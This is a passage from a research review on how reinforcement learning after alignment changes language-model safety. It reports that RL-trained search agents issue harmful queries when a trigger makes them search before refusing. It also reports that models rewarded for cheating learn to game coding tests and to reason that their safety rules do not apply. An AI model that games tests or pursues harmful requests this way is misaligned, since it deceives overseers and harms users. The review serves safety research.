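Cho and colleagues prove that, when success and safety are related, safety can change by at most the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two path distributions. With $\beta=0.0001$, the optimal model puts practically all its probability on the most successful paths. If those paths together had a probability of 0.3 under the reference model, the divergence is $1/0.3-1\approx2.33$ and the bound is 1.53. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound allows any change, and the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

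### Safety at successive training stages

OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints after SFT, after preference training with DPO, and after RL. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share of unsafe final answers.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
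| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Think is the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, so RL did not cause most of the loss in safety here. The stages used different data and objectives, so the table can't isolate the effect of RL. Models trained with RL directly from the base model varied widely. On SORRY-Bench, the one trained on maths gave unsafe answers 35.1% of the time, close to the base model's rate, and the one trained on general tasks did so 55.7% of the time.

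*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) gives some evidence that RL can preserve more than plain refusals. It tested whether OLMo-3.1-32B would comply with a harmful request when the prompt was filled with examples of an assistant complying with requests. After SFT, adding examples of harmless compliance made the model more likely to comply with the harmful request. This effect was no longer detectable after DPO, and it did not return after reasoning RL.

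Safety also depends on whether the finished model thinks before answering. Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first. In tests by Latif's group, turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points across four model sizes, though the 1.7-point rise for the 8B model was not statistically clear. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports that the same 8B model's safety score on deceptive requests fell from 0.90 to 0.71 with thinking on. Both modes use the same weights, so no weight penalty can measure this difference. A developer who anchors a chat model and then teaches it to reason at length would have to test the thinking mode separately.

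### Search agents that refuse until they search

Refusals can appear intact after RL while related behaviour gets much worse. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 chat models (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama-3.2-3B to use a search engine. The training data were ordinary factual questions, and the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched the correct one. They trained each model once with every combination of RL algorithm (GRPO or the older PPO) and search source (Wikipedia or the web), for 16 runs in total.

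They then scored refusals, answers and search queries on 871 harmful requests, with a language model as the judge. On plain requests, the RL-trained models' refusal scores were within a point of the original chat models'. They often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. But the RL-trained Llama still issued harmful queries for 57.1% of the requests when it could search the web.

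The others failed when a short trigger made them search before they could refuse. The RL-trained models then issued one harmful query after another, each for a different part of the request, while the original chat models more often searched for something safe and stopped. Search safety was up to 68.6% lower for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama than for the original models. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while search safety under the trigger fell.

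One reason may be that the reward favoured queries that closely match the user's question. Such queries help find the answer to a factual question, but they also find harmful instructions when the request is harmful. Even a wrong final answer earned some reward if the search results contained the right one.

All these runs included an output KL penalty of strength 0.001, applied to the text the model generated while answering factual questions, so it covered no harmful requests. This fits the earlier argument that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the kind of penalty. However, the penalty was weak, and Yang and colleagues did not try raising it to protect safety.

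Their remedy changes the reward. Before training, they identified the direction in the chat model's activations that separates harmful searches from harmless ones. During RL, a frozen copy of the chat model processes the text up to the point where the search begins, and the reward falls if the copy's activation there points in the harmful direction. Training with this reward on only harmless questions restored search safety to its original level within 200 steps, with little loss of accuracy.

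The remedy runs also used a KL strength of 0.01, ten times the usual one. That probably doesn't explain the result, because a penalty on a random direction recovered nothing. The method finds a safety direction but doesn't constrain the trained model's weights or activations. It uses the aligned model to help evaluate the text that the trained model writes, so it has more in common with an output penalty than with a weight anchor. Yang and colleagues tested it against the same trigger that exposed the problem, so it might not hold against attacks designed to get around it.

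### Rewards that favour bad behaviour

The reward in the maths and search runs was not meant to favour harm. Sometimes, though, the reward reinforces bad behaviour, as when a coding task lets a model pass the tests by cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied how well earlier alignment training withstands such rewards. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then applied RL that rewarded breaking those rules.

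In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched the original model after 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but their rate still reached 65%. Compliance with plain harmful requests hardly rose, partly because the reward also penalized it.

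In another experiment, the models trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On a set of impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on these problems, but they cheated less than the original model on written tasks that differed from the training tasks. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, even though earlier documents had described cheating as acceptable. As evidence that some alignment training lasts, they cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later capability RL.

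When models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers, they reasoned in 92% of cases that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model. The trained models could still bring up their rules while breaking them. This suggests a difficulty for methods that try to locate safety in the weights, because protecting whatever weights store the rules might not have preserved the refusals.

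*Bait* (2026) reports that several groups found RL with a harmful reward more destructive than SFT on harmful examples. Jia and colleagues, however, used RL with a safety reward on reasoning models and got more consistent safety gains than with SFT, without the loss of reasoning ability. RL's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on what the reward favours, and a test on maths problems with a reliable checker is close to the best case.

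### KL penalties in reasoning RL

GRPO's clipping, which is meant to limit each update, has no effect when the algorithm makes only one update per batch of samples, because the clipped ratio is exactly 1 until the weights change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that PPO and GRPO often run this way on language models, and that the KL penalty is then the main restraint. Tülu 3, an open model family, used four updates per batch at 8B and 70B parameters, but one at 405B to keep training stable. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the model drifts.

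Developers have reasons to drop the penalty anyway. DeepSeek has reported better results in mathematics with a weak KL term or none. This fits the analysis in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), in which a penalty toward a fixed model holds back a run that needs to move far from it. The paper also calls removing the penalty "often unwise", because the model chooses among a huge number of possible outputs and rarely earns a reward. Both arguments concern whether training works, not whether the model stays safe.

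To measure how much the penalty interferes with learning, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for one pass over 1,000 GSM8K problems, using three random seeds, and tested it on 100 held-out problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 90.66% |
| GRPO, KL strength 0.1 | 87.66% |
| GRPO, KL strength 0.3 | 78.3% |
| GRPO, KL strength 1.0 | 61.3% |
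| GRPO, with 5% ordinary instruction data | 91.3% |

The three-point drop in score from a penalty strength of 0.1 is small enough to be chance, since scores without a penalty varied by about three points between seeds. The drops at 0.3 and 1.0 are real, and at 1.0 the model ended up worse than before training. Because 0.1 is at least a hundred times the strength in the runs by Cho's group, developers may be able to strengthen the penalty a lot before it hurts learning. That conclusion comes from a small model and an easy dataset, where a model doesn't have to change how it reasons much.

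Kaczér and colleagues did not score safety in this experiment. Their earlier tests with bad legal and medical advice showed that the penalty can prevent broad misalignment in SFT, but we can't tell from the GRPO runs whether a strength of 0.1 would preserve refusals. Training on instruction data with SFT in alternating batches did not reduce accuracy, so replaying refusals in the same way during RL might also have little effect on accuracy.

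### Weight anchors and projections in RL

Latif and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of a weight anchor in RL, using one to help restore safety. They started from VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, and rewarded it for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They trained it with evolution strategies, which needs no gradients. Each step makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights toward the copies that did best. The anchored version adds anchored weight decay, the form of proximal L2 penalty described earlier.

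| Training | Unsafe responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies, anchored | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The two evolution runs differed only in the anchor, and the gap in unsafe responses between them has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.1 points. So a proximal L2 penalty did not stop this model from learning from a reward. But the training was for safety, and the anchor pulled toward the weights of the less safe reasoning model. The anchor may have helped by keeping the model from overfitting its 30 training prompts. If so, the result is little evidence about whether an anchor can preserve refusals during maths training.

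The GRPO row isn't a fair comparison between an output penalty and a weight penalty, because that run used a different algorithm and 1,000 prompts instead of 30. Each row comes from a single run. The same model gave the training rewards and judged the final test, and Latif's group had already checked earlier versions on the same test prompts.

Other groups have fitted output penalties and projections into RL, also to protect abilities from safety training:

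- *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a KL penalty toward the model as it was before safety training, on harmless prompts only. This is meant to prevent needless refusals while leaving the model free to change its answers to harmful requests.
- *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) builds a null-space projector like GuardSpace's from general prompts and applies it to the safety gradient.
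- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains on safety and reasoning together. When the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that would reduce reasoning.

Mathematically, a developer could swap the roles. Building the projector from harmful prompts and applying it to the reasoning gradient would give an RL version of GuardSpace, and reversing *SAVeR²* would give an RL version of A-GEM. But these guarantees hold only to first order at each step, and capability runs can be much longer than safety runs, so the small leftover changes have more time to add up.

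At least one recent paper has tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) inside PPO, but with control agents instead of language models. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that EWC reduced forgetting when the agents learned several tasks in turn, but the agents still got worse at earlier tasks. Changing the penalty strength did not help much. Stronger penalties probably made new tasks harder to learn, a problem other groups have also encountered.

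### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have held a language model's weights near their aligned values during a large reasoning RL run and then measured refusals. Each of the small tests above lacks part of that design. Cho's group measured safety without varying the penalty, Kaczér's group varied the penalty but did not measure safety, and Latif's group anchored to a model that needed to become safer.

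A useful test would start from one safety-trained model and train every copy for thousands of steps on the same maths and code problems with the same optimizer. One copy would have no constraint. Others would each use one constraint: an output KL penalty on the training problems, an output KL penalty on harmful prompts, a proximal L2 penalty, EWC with Fisher values from refusals, or a null-space projection built from harmful prompts. Each constraint would need to be run at several strengths to compare safety at equal reasoning scores. Another copy would use a lower learning rate, to check that a constraint does better than simply training less, and one more would have ordinary refusal examples mixed into its training.

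Developers would need to choose the reference model carefully, because safety keeps changing during post-training and an anchor would preserve the faults of whichever checkpoint they picked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that safety RL improved refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT model but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed about half of the first change and nearly all of the second. The OLMo 3 models would be a practical starting point, since *Olmo 3* (2025) publishes safety scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final models.

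The tests would have to go beyond plain harmful requests, because the search agents passed those. They should include harmless requests that look dangerous, attacks that make the model act before it can refuse, and coding tasks that reward cheating, with thinking on and off where the model allows it. Distinguishing an attack success rate of 10% from one of 13% with the usual 80% statistical power would take about 1,800 prompts per model, more than any of these groups used. Each setting would also need several training runs to show that the difference isn't due to chance.
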